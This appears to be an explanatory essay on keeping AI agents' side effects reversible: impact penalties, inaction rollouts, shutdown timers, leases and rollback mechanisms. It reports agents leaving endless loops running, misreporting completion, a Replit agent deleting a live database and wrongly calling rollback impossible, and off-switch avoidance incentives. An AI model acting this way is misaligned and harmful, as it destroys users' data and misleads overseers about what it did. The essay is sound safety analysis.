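Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a different measure, called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. The penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the total change in how much of each reward the agent could still collect, compared with doing nothing (written $\varnothing$):

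$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \bigr|.$$

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off can collect more reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

Turner and colleagues use a shutdown example to show why this formula also needs rollouts. An agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Its only extra reward is 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the agent can collect a total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$ if it disables the switch at the first step. Doing nothing at the first step should lose the agent nearly all of this reward, but $Q$ is calculated as if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and it can still disable the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues therefore put the value of doing nothing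 at 249 and the penalty at 1. By their own definition of the reward, the value should be 250 and the penalty zero, since the agent stays on either way.

With a rollout, the agent also does nothing at the second step. It is then off in one simulation and on in the other, and the penalty is about 250.

In their experiments on small grid worlds, the version without rollouts failed the shutdown test for this reason. The versions that planned with a model simulated inaction up to the ninth time step, in episodes of at most 20 steps. That was long enough to cover a shutdown after two steps, but a comparison at a single later step misses anything that happens after it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this research, lists choosing a long enough window as an open difficulty.

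### The door and the jump

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper also has an example where inaction rollouts produce the wrong result. An agent must open the door of a house to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default if it does nothing, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and does not reduce the earlier penalty. Under Turner and colleagues' penalty, which counts every change from the default, saving the vase would add a second penalty.

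Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise the opposite complaint in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. In an inaction rollout, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. An agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so the rollout predicts a fall and the penalty discourages a jump that the agent could have landed safely. The same problem arises in much software work. An administrator who moves a database may stop the service, copy the data and restart the service, but a rollout after the first step predicts that the service stays down for good.

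Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action. This would allow for the landing, but it assumes the agent will still be there to carry it out.

### Comparing with the start of the episode

Krakovna and colleagues address the door example by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. In that baseline state, the door is shut and the vase is intact. The agent now has a reason to close the door, because doing so brings the current state closer to the baseline, while leaving it open moves the state away.

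The disadvantage is that the agent may also undo its own work. In the 2018 paper, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour, which they call offsetting, in experiments with the start-of-episode baseline.

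A 2020 proposal uses the task reward to stop an agent from undoing its work. An agent that rescues a vase, for example, would be rewarded in every state where the vase is safe instead of once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no single finished state to reward. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off.

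Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can do severe harm if people have come to rely on that change. They consider a compromise in which the baseline goes back only a fixed number of steps. The agent would close the door it had just opened, but would have no reason to reverse last year's changes. Effects that take more than that number of steps to appear would again go uncounted.

The evidence that the start-of-episode baseline works for delayed effects comes mostly from the door example. The 2020 experiments tested whether agents broke vases, trapped boxes or interfered with a person's meal, and the damage in those tests was immediate.

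The method can also miss delayed consequences when a session ends early. It scores the agent's final state by how well an agent could carry out future tasks from there, assuming that this future agent acts as well as possible. In the invoice case, every invoice still exists at 16:12. If a future task needed them, the best policy would start by restoring the retention setting, well before 02:00. The penalty would therefore be close to zero, even though nobody is going to restore the setting.

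An inaction rollout describes what happens if the agent stops at a given point. This is realistic for the last action of a session but not for most earlier ones. A predictive safety filter avoids this mismatch because its terminal condition applies only to the end of a plan. Suppose the filter uses $\mathcal{T}_\varnothing$ as its terminal set and has a constraint that the vase stays intact. It lets the agent open the door because an acceptable plan exists in which the agent closes it again. If the agent then tries to walk to the shop with the door still open, the vase would break, so the filter makes the agent close the door first. The filter also allows a jump if the plan includes the landing.

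This solution requires someone to have written down that the vase matters. Side-effect penalties are meant to work without a list of constraints, so they compare outcomes with a default.

### Safety without further control

Doing nothing has two roles in these methods. In a filter with $\mathcal{T}_\varnothing$ as its terminal set, it is the backup policy, so it has to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues use it only to represent what would have happened anyway, and they say it need not be safe.

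Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if the agent driving it does nothing. If both rollouts end in the same crash, comparing them shows no harm. Starting the comparison earlier may not help, because an agent that takes over from a human driver begins with the car already moving.

Engineers deal with this by choosing paths on which a loss of control does no damage. Suppose a spacecraft is approaching a space station from behind, on a circular orbit 1 kilometre below the station's. If its thrusters fail, it keeps gaining about $3\pi \times 1 \approx 9.4$ kilometres on the station with every orbit and passes safely underneath. It must leave that orbit to dock, but the designers can choose a route on which it would still drift clear after a failure at any point.

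A plan for a car usually has to meet a weaker requirement, which is to end with the car stopped somewhere it can stay. A car that needs four seconds to stop is safe without control only after those four seconds.

An agent that closes the door before it leaves meets the car's standard. It would meet the spacecraft's standard only if cutting it off at any moment, even while the door was open, would not harm the vase. The difference matters for software because a crash, a spending limit or a lost connection can end a session before the agent closes the door.

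Safety without control may also last only a limited time. Air drag slowly changes the orbits of both the spacecraft and the station, so a path that is clear for a day may not be clear for a month. Suppose a state is guaranteed to stay safe for $T$ hours of inaction. After one hour, the guarantee covers only $T - 1$ more hours, so the states with a $T$-hour guarantee do not form an invariant set. They are still useful if somebody takes over within $T$ hours.

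If an agent finishes at 17:00 on a Friday and the staff return at 09:00 on Monday, $T$ has to be at least 64 hours. The staff must also know what to look for. The 60-day retention setting deletes nothing for about 20 nights, so on Monday they would find every record in place and have no reason to intervene.

### Processes that agents leave running

So far, inaction has meant that the agent does nothing while the rest of the system carries on. An agent can make the distinction between action and inaction less clear by starting a program that keeps acting after the session ends, even if the agent is turned off.

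The best evidence on what happens after an agent stops acting comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines and could use email and a chat server, run commands and schedule jobs.

In one case study, a person tried four times to get two agents they did not own, Ash and Flux, into an endless loop. Both agents used the language model Kimi K2.5.

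| Request | What happened | Still active afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Check for recently changed files until nothing changes | Ash waited about three minutes, found no more changes and stopped | Nothing |
| Write the time of each check into a file, and watch whether the file goes out of date | Ash started one script to update the file and another to monitor it, then announced "Setup Complete!" | Two loops with no end condition |
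| Compare notes with the other agent | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and ended the exchange after about six minutes | Nothing reported |
| Reply to each of the other agent's messages with a comment and a question | The agents talked for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens | The conversation, and a scheduled job to check for new messages |

After the second request, the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. But it did not stop the two processes it had already started, and it offered to build a version that could handle more files. Like the agents that had a simulator and gained little from it, Ash did not change what it did in response to a correct forecast.

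The damage was small. Sixty thousand tokens over nine days is less than 7,000 a day, and two small scripts do not burden a server much. But neither script had a stopping condition, and an agent that does the same thing for every monitoring request will gradually fill a machine with such scripts. In another case, two agents each agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher and kept a file that grew with every exchange. The same researcher then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, which put the mail server out of service. The agents did not tell their owner that storage use was growing.

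These individual cases do not show how often agents leave processes behind. The researchers designed the requests to cause loops, and the request to watch a file did not include a stopping time. A human programmer might have written the same script, but would probably have asked how long it should run. The scheduling software was also unreliable during the study, and many jobs failed to start, so the agents may have left fewer processes behind than they would have on a working system.

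Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how rarely the agents scheduled work on their own initiative. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents usually went back to their owners for instructions. The processes in the table came from agents complying with requests, not trying to extend their own activity.

An agent may also be unable to stop even after it says it has. When a researcher pressed Ash to leave the chat server, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still replied whenever somebody new addressed it, because each message started another turn and Ash could not block messages.

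Businesses have the same problem with triggers, which are rules that start an agent when a record meets some condition. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026), a badly configured trigger can start an agent on the same incident five or more times a day, across dozens of records, for several days in a row. ServiceNow now offers an automatic cut-off, which by default disables the agent after 25 different records have each triggered it five times within 24 hours on three consecutive days. An agent can therefore run 375 times or more before it is disabled. That is reasonable for controlling costs, the feature's stated purpose, but very late if each run does harm.

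### When an agent's authority ends

The obvious way to handle a process without an end is to set a time limit. AWS advises developers to put timeouts on the functions their agents call, because an external system may be running slow tasks that are not visible to the agent. The limit should be at least as long as the work could properly take.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, limits the agent's authority as a whole. An agent may act only within a scope agreed with the user, which covers its goals, the side effects the user accepts and when it must ask. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, after which the agent must stop acting until somebody confirms a new scope. In one example, the agent proposes to book a business trip for at most $4,000 and to finish within 24 hours.

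The document recommends storing the scope as a record with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce the limit itself. An agent's own decision to stop may not be enough, as Ash's announcements showed.

Agents may not start sub-agents without authorisation, and anyone they delegate work to must keep to the same scope and obey any request to stop. Otherwise, a timer on one agent would achieve little, because another could continue its work. Naiff and Goel describe a similar loophole in side-effect penalties, where an agent penalised for gaining power can build a sub-agent to hold the power instead.

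OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date these rules to 12 September 2025, and the announcements of later updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to them. The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully follow the document.

Even with perfect compliance, the timer would stop the agent's actions but not their effects. The agent in the invoice case finished within minutes, so no sensible timer would have saved the invoices. It is also unclear whether Ash's two loops would have had to stop when the timer ran out, because the rule on delegation covers sub-agents and third parties but does not mention ordinary scripts.

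The timer can also create a dangerous state by interrupting the agent. Suppose an agent turns off a nightly backup at 16:50 so that it can move a database, and plans to turn the backup on again at 17:10. If its authority ends at 17:00, it has to stop with the backup off. The agent could avoid this by asking for more time before it starts, or by arranging for the system to turn the backup on again automatically.

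The *Model Spec* partly covers such interruptions by advising an agent that plans an irreversible action to prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by saving a copy first or writing down how to reverse what it has done. But turning off a backup is easy to reverse, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the advice does not apply. The danger comes from the agent's absence at 17:10, so a rule that covered this case would have to apply to every change the agent intends to follow up on.

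An end time on each background process would have stopped Ash's loops safely, because nothing depended on them. A script that renews a website's certificate should not have one, because the site, like the circling vehicle, needs continuing control. An agent that sets up such a script can safely stop acting only if somebody else has agreed to keep the script running after the session ends.

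## Ending a plan in a state that can still be undone

A software agent rarely leaves a system fully settled, but it can often leave a change that somebody can still reverse. For delayed effects, this may be the most practical substitute for a terminal set. The agent's plan would have to end in a state where a tested way to reverse the change is available. Something other than the agent would have to carry out the reversal, because the agent's session may end before the delayed effects appear.

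Another reason not to rely on the agent for the repair is that it may be wrong about what can be undone. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes how a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 and then said that a rollback would be impossible. The customer tried one anyway, and it worked. An agent with a false record of what it did is also likely to reverse it wrongly. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI agent tried to create a folder, did not notice that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by moving them one by one into the folder that did not exist. When the user asked it to reverse this, it could not, because its record still placed the files in the missing folder.

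### Changes that revert unless someone confirms them

An engineer configuring a router remotely can cut off their own connection with one wrong line and then have no way to correct it. Juniper's network devices have a command, "commit confirmed", that guards against this. According to Juniper's *Commit the Configuration*, the device starts using the new configuration at once but returns to the previous one after 10 minutes unless the engineer confirms the change, so a change that locks the engineer out is undone automatically.

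The device's operating system is the backup policy here. It works without a connection to the engineer and without checking whether the change was good. If an agent made the change and then crashed, the operating system would restore the old configuration with no further action from the agent.

Programs can use the same mechanism. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes a deadline that can be set from one second to about 136 years. If another application ends the program's session before the program confirms the change, the earlier configuration returns. A program can also postpone the deadline any number of times, so an agent stuck in a loop could keep an unchecked change in force indefinitely.

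### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited period. They designed leases for file servers whose clients keep local copies of files. A client with a ten-second lease can use its copy for ten seconds without checking with the server, which blocks any change to the file during that time unless the client approves it.

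If the client crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. If the server crashes, it must still honour the leases it granted. The simplest way is to delay all changes after it restarts for the length of the longest lease.

Vault, a HashiCorp program that issues passwords and access keys, puts leases on these credentials. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that Vault can revoke a credential automatically when its lease expires, so the holder has to keep renewing the lease. When Vault revokes an access token, it also revokes every lease created with that token. An agent therefore can't prolong its access by using a token to obtain more credentials. Vault reloads all leases at start-up, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*, so a restart doesn't make a temporary credential permanent.

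In both systems, the server that granted the lease acts as the backup policy. It ends the holder's access but leaves the holder's changes in place. An agent with a one-hour lease could lower a retention period in the first minute, and the lease's expiry would not restore it. Expiry can also cause harm if the holder still needed the lease, as happened to EC2 in the AWS outage.

### Deletion with a recovery period

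Google's cloud storage service keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and customers can extend this to 90 days. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* explains that nobody can read or change a deleted file during this period, but a user can restore it. This also applies to files deleted by an automatic age rule, so a user could restore files that were deleted because of a badly chosen retention period.

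The service only keeps the files available, so a person has to notice the loss and restore them. If nobody does this before the period ends, the service deletes the files permanently.

Destroying an encryption key makes all the data encrypted with it unreadable, so AWS waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key that a customer has scheduled for deletion. The key stops working as soon as its deletion is scheduled. A program that still needs it will fail, revealing the mistake while the customer can still cancel the deletion. An alarm can also report attempts to use the key.

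This warning does not cover every use of a key. A program that uses the key once a year may not need it during the waiting period. Some keys also have a public half that people can use outside AWS. They can keep encrypting messages with it without seeing an error, but nobody will be able to read those messages once AWS has destroyed the private half.

### Staged rollouts with an observation period

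In a 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted in comments to a US standards agency, the AWS engineer Clare Liguori wrote that Amazon watches each stage of a rollout before starting the next. For a typical release, Amazon waits at least one hour after the first machine in each stage, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions.

If an alarm for errors, slow responses or overload goes off during these periods, the deployment system starts restoring the old version, often before the engineer on call begins to investigate. The deployment system is therefore the backup policy, and the engineer helps if restoring the old version isn't enough.

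Changes to settings can have much shorter observation periods. AppConfig, an AWS service that distributes settings to programs, has predefined strategies that monitor alarms for 1 to 30 minutes, according to AWS's *Using predefined deployment strategies* (2026). Customers can choose a longer period, up to 24 hours. AWS's *Monitoring deployments for automatic rollback* adds that AppConfig also reverses a change if an alarm lacks the data to judge it, so a broken monitor isn't treated as a sign that the change is safe. After the observation period, someone has to request the reversal.

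### Sagas

An interruption can leave a task half done, like the database move that stopped with the backup off. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long database job into smaller transactions, with compensating transactions that can make up for the steps already done. The database system guarantees that either the whole job, called a saga, completes or the compensating transactions run.

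Suppose the database move is a saga with four steps: turn off the backup, copy the data, switch users to the copy, and turn the backup on again. If the third step fails, the database system runs compensating transactions that delete the copy and turn the backup on again. The system acts as the backup policy here, but somebody has to write the compensating transactions beforehand. Other transactions can run between the steps, so they may already have used data that the compensation removes.

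A saga protects a task against interruption, but it doesn't help if the task completes and turns out badly. For example, lowering a retention period would be a one-step saga, and that step would succeed long before the deletion job ran.

The five mechanisms differ most in what happens if no person intervenes:

| Mechanism | What starts the reversal | What carries it out | Outcome if no person intervenes |
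|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed commit | No confirmation by the deadline | The device | The old configuration returns |
| Lease | No renewal | The server that granted it | Access ends, but changes stay |
| Recovery period | Somebody notices the loss | A person | The loss becomes permanent |
| Staged rollout | An alarm or missing data | The deployment system | The change stays unless an alarm goes off |
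| Saga | A failed step | The database system | Compensation for the completed steps |

### Two timing conditions

Whether any of these mechanisms protects against a delayed effect depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the effect appears a time $t_{\text{delay}}$ after the action. An observation period $t_{\text{obs}}$ that ends before then is as uninformative as a lookahead shorter than the delay, so the observation condition is

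$$t_{\text{obs}} > t_{\text{delay}}.$$

In practice the period must be slightly longer, because an application needs time to produce errors and set off an alarm, as AWS points out.

If the harm does appear, somebody must repair it while a reversal is still possible. The repair is complete at $t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}}$ after the action. An undo window that lasts $t_{\text{undo}}$ from the effect closes at $t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{undo}}$. The delay cancels, which leaves the undo condition:

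$$t_{\text{undo}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}}.$$

In the support-records example, the agent changed the setting at 15:00 and the deletion came 11 hours later. Suppose the staff notice the loss after 16 days and need one day to repair it.

| Safeguard | When it ends | What it has to outlast | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour confirmation timer | 17:00 | The job at 02:00 | 9 hours too short |
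| Backups kept for seven days | 7 days after the deletion | 17 days to notice and repair | 10 days too short |
| 30-day recovery period | 30 days after the deletion | 17 days to notice and repair | 13 days to spare |

If nobody confirmed the change, the timer would protect the records by restoring the old setting at 17:00, well before the job read it. But if the agent looked at the server at 16:55, found every record in place and confirmed the change, the deletion would go ahead. Two hours without a deletion would not show that the change was safe, because the job would not yet have read the new setting. Google's default recovery period of seven days would also be too short here, so the company would have to extend it in advance.

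The observation period has to be long enough, and the alarms have to monitor the right thing. Amazon's typical 12-hour observation period after the first region would run from 15:00 to 03:00 and include the deletion job. But the usual alarms would not go off, because a job that successfully deletes old records causes no errors and little extra load. Somebody would have to add an alarm for a sudden fall in the number of records.

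The period for undoing an action has to start when the action takes effect. Suppose the agent chooses 60 days instead of 9, so the first deletion comes about 20 days later, and the company's only safeguard is a copy made on the day of the change and kept for 30 days. The staff would notice on day 36, six days after the copy was gone. A 30-day recovery period that starts with each deletion would still give them enough time.

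### Why the remaining time matters

The margin $t_{\text{undo}} - t_{\text{notice}} - t_{\text{repair}}$ works like the braking car's distance to spare. With a 30-day recovery period, 16 days until the staff notice the deletion, and one day for the repair, the margin starts at 13 days. When the staff notice, 14 days of the window remain and the repair still takes one, so the margin is still 13 days. The time left in the window and the time until the repair is finished shrink at the same rate, as the gap and the stopping distance did under full braking. This keeps the state within the terminal set.

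If nobody is checking the records, the time left to undo the action shrinks, but the time needed to notice and repair a problem does not. Like the coasting car, the system eventually reaches a point where a repair can no longer finish in time. The undo condition therefore requires upper limits, not just averages, for the time to notice and the time to repair.

The server breaks the company's constraint from 02:00 until somebody restores the records, so these states are safe only under a weaker constraint, such as "every record exists or can be restored within 17 days". A company might accept that for old support records, but a hospital could not accept it for the records of patients on its wards.

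### Published detection and rollback times

In 2023, the workplace messaging company Slack began a programme to reduce the harm from its own changes, which had triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. Slack's *Deploy Safety* sets a goal of detecting and repairing problems within 10 minutes automatically, or 20 minutes manually. The company also wants to detect a bad release before it reaches 10% of the machines.

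Slack's hours of customer impact fell by 90% between its worst quarter, February to April 2024, and January 2025. Slack reports a dramatic improvement after it introduced automatic rollbacks, many of which kept the impact below 10 minutes in the service where it tried them first. This is good evidence that automatic reversal helps, but the size of the fall is less reliable evidence of how much, because the comparison starts from an unusually bad quarter and Slack was working on several other improvements at the same time. Slack does not publish the typical time to detection or rollback.

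In the three cloud outages of 2025, engineers removed the immediate cause between 40 minutes and a little over three hours after the failures began. Customers or alarms could detect these failures quickly, as they could the incidents at Slack.

Quiet losses can take much longer to notice. Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may need hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. Microsoft keeps deleted passwords and encryption keys for 90 days by default to give users time to notice the deletion. Neither Kaffes nor Microsoft gives measurements of how long this takes, and the 16 days in the example are also an assumption. A company that doesn't know how long it takes to notice a loss can limit that time by scheduling a check.

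### Effects that nobody can recall

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, messages and the deletion or overwriting of data as irreversible actions. Deletion can be reversed in a system with a recovery period, but treating the other actions as irreversible is a sensible starting point. As Vanlightly notes, an email can't be unread. If somebody has copied confidential data, removing the original leaves the copy. A refund can compensate for a mistaken payment, but the recipient may refuse to return the money or may already have spent it.

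For these effects, $t_{\text{undo}}$ is zero, so the undo condition fails however quickly somebody notices. The remedy is to delay the action. A mail server could hold an agent's messages for an hour before it sends them, and a bank could hold a payment overnight. The delay only helps if somebody checks the message or payment before it goes out.

Restoring a value also doesn't correct the decisions people made using the wrong one. Kaffes recommends keeping a record of what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on it next. If an agent enters a wrong price on Monday and a customer receives a quotation based on it on Tuesday, the company can use this record to find out whom to contact after correcting the price.

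### Reversals that fail or do harm

A reversal can fail because the old version of a program can't read the current data. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a new version that compresses data before saving it. Once the new version has saved some compressed data, restoring the old version would cause errors because it can't read that data.

Even changing a single number can create this problem. Suppose two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. If an engineer updates one server to send its signal every ten seconds, the other still expects one after five and disconnects. While a rollback is in progress, some servers again have the old setting and others have the new one.

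Amazon's engineers therefore test the reversal as well as the change. In a copy of the live system, they install the new version on about half the machines, then on all of them, and then put the old version back. Each stage lasts long enough for every batch job to run at least once. The test takes about three nights with a nightly job, and would take about three months with a monthly one unless the engineers could trigger the job early.

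A successful restoration may still be incomplete. Microsoft warns that recovering a deleted key store does not bring back the rules about who may use it, so somebody has to recreate them. That work counts toward $t_{\text{repair}}$. In the support-records example, the staff would also have to change the retention period back before restoring the records, or the next nightly job would delete them again.

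Automatic reversal can also remove a good change. AWS advises customers to roll back when an alarm goes off, even before they know whether the new release caused the problem. This usually limits the damage, but if the release fixed a security flaw and the alarm had another cause, the rollback reopens the flaw. Reversal can fail to happen, too. AppConfig does not reverse a change if somebody has disabled the alarm's actions, so an agent that silenced a noisy alarm could unintentionally switch off the backup policy.

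### Later changes that close the undo window

A terminal set must be invariant, but a later action can rule out a reversal that was possible before. For example, when Amazon changes a data format, engineers first install a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, then install a version that writes the new one. They can reverse either phase by itself, but after the second they can't return to the original program, because it can't read the new data. They usually wait a few days between the phases to make sure they won't need to go back that far.

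An agent working on several tasks could lose the chance to undo an action without noticing. Suppose it deletes old records to free space and then fills the space with other data. A backup elsewhere may still hold the records, but the server no longer has room to restore them.

The system stays in the terminal set only if the undo window survives whatever the agent and other users do later. On Google's service, a change to the recovery period applies only to files deleted afterwards. In the support-records example, if the agent switched the feature off at 15:10, the deletion at 02:00 would be permanent. Deleting the whole project also makes everything in it unrecoverable.

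Microsoft's key store has stronger protection. Customers set the length of the recovery period when they create the store and cannot change it afterwards. Permanent deletion before the period ends requires a separate permission, which an owner can withhold from an agent. Microsoft states that if an optional feature called purge protection is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can permanently delete the contents early.

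The agent also shouldn't choose how long its own actions can be undone. AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes a setting that lets an owner restrict which waiting periods a user may select before a key is deleted, so the owner could require an agent to use the full 30 days. For AppConfig, AWS's *appconfig-deployment-strategy-minimum-final-bake-time* describes a rule that reports observation periods below a minimum, 30 minutes by default, but doesn't block them.

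### A scheduled follow-up check

A company could have an agent check later what its change did. In the support-records example, a check at 09:00 the next morning would come seven hours after the deletion. With one day for repair, the undo condition would require a window of only 31 hours, so Google's seven-day default would be long enough.

The check must run after the effect appears and early enough to leave time for the repair:

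$$t_{\text{delay}} < t_{\text{check}} \le t_{\text{delay}} + t_{\text{undo}} - t_{\text{repair}}.$$

With a seven-day window and a one-day repair, that means any time in the six days after the deletion. If the agent doesn't know the delay, one check may come too early. The 60-day setting would pass every check for about 20 days, so the company would need to repeat the check daily or trigger it the first night the job deletes something.

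A scheduler outside the session has to start the later check, because the agent's promise to look again is not a backup policy. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, many scheduled jobs failed to start, so a missed check must alert somebody or trigger the reversal. The session that runs the check also needs valid credentials and authority to act. If the agent's credentials expired after one hour, a check the next morning could not even read the records.

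The new session must also know what to look for. Before making the change, the agent could save the number of records from each of the past 90 days. An ordinary program could later compare new counts with the saved ones and restore the setting if they had fallen unexpectedly. This is safer than asking a language model whether everything looks fine, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

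A confirmation timer could connect these parts. The agent would make the change at 15:00 with a deadline of 20 hours, and the program would confirm it at 09:00 the next day only if the counts were right. If the check failed or never ran, the old setting would return at 11:00. The timer restores only the setting, so the company would need a separate procedure to restore the deleted records during the recovery period, and a person or program responsible for running it.

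### The cost of waiting

Observation periods delay useful changes too. A typical release at Amazon takes four or five business days to reach every region. Brooker (2022) points out that releasing software also reduces risk, because it lets engineers fix known flaws. A security fix that takes five days to reach every region leaves some customers exposed until then. For urgent changes, AWS shortens the wait but requires a review by very experienced engineers and has people watch the release.

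Waiting can hold up other people's work. Juniper's devices let an engineer schedule a change for later, but nobody else can commit a change until the scheduled one takes effect or somebody cancels it. The confirmation timer can undo good changes. Owen (2022), writing on a mailing list for network operators, complains of losing some because the device sounded its alert only after reverting them. Owen could recover them easily, but an agent that had already ended its session would not detect the loss.

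Amazon's teams also avoid releases at times when repair would be slow. Many exclude Fridays and late afternoons, because a problem may take hours to appear and engineers take longer to respond at night. But if changes pile up while releases are paused, the next release is larger and more likely to cause problems.

Agents could make this problem worse because they can make so many changes. If a company's agents make 100 changes a day and each has a 20-hour observation period, about 83 changes are under observation at any time. When an alarm goes off, it may be unclear which one to reverse. Amazon's system rolls back all of a team's ongoing releases in the affected region. Doing the same with 83 changes could undo 82 good ones, some of which agents may have already built on.

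Keeping a reversal available also costs money. A company can make rollback almost immediate by running the old version of its software alongside the new one, but AWS notes that this doubles infrastructure costs while both are running. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that customers pay the same rate to store deleted files as live ones. Instaclustr, which manages databases for other companies, cited this charge when it switched the feature off. For most of its products, it relies on seven days of backups instead.

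A recovery period can cost little compared with what shorter retention saves. Suppose the company creates the same amount of data each day and did mean to cut retention from 90 days to 9. Without a recovery period, it would store 90% less.

| Recovery period | Days of data stored | Saving compared with 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 90% |
| 7 days | 16 | 82% |
| 30 days | 39 | 57% |
| 90 days | 99 | None, costs rise by 10% |

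A check the next morning would therefore let the company use the seven-day recovery period and keep most of the saving. Without a check, it would need at least 17 days, and even that would be enough only if the staff noticed the loss within 16. An agent that measured success by the storage bill would favour no recovery period, so there is good reason to keep that setting outside its control.
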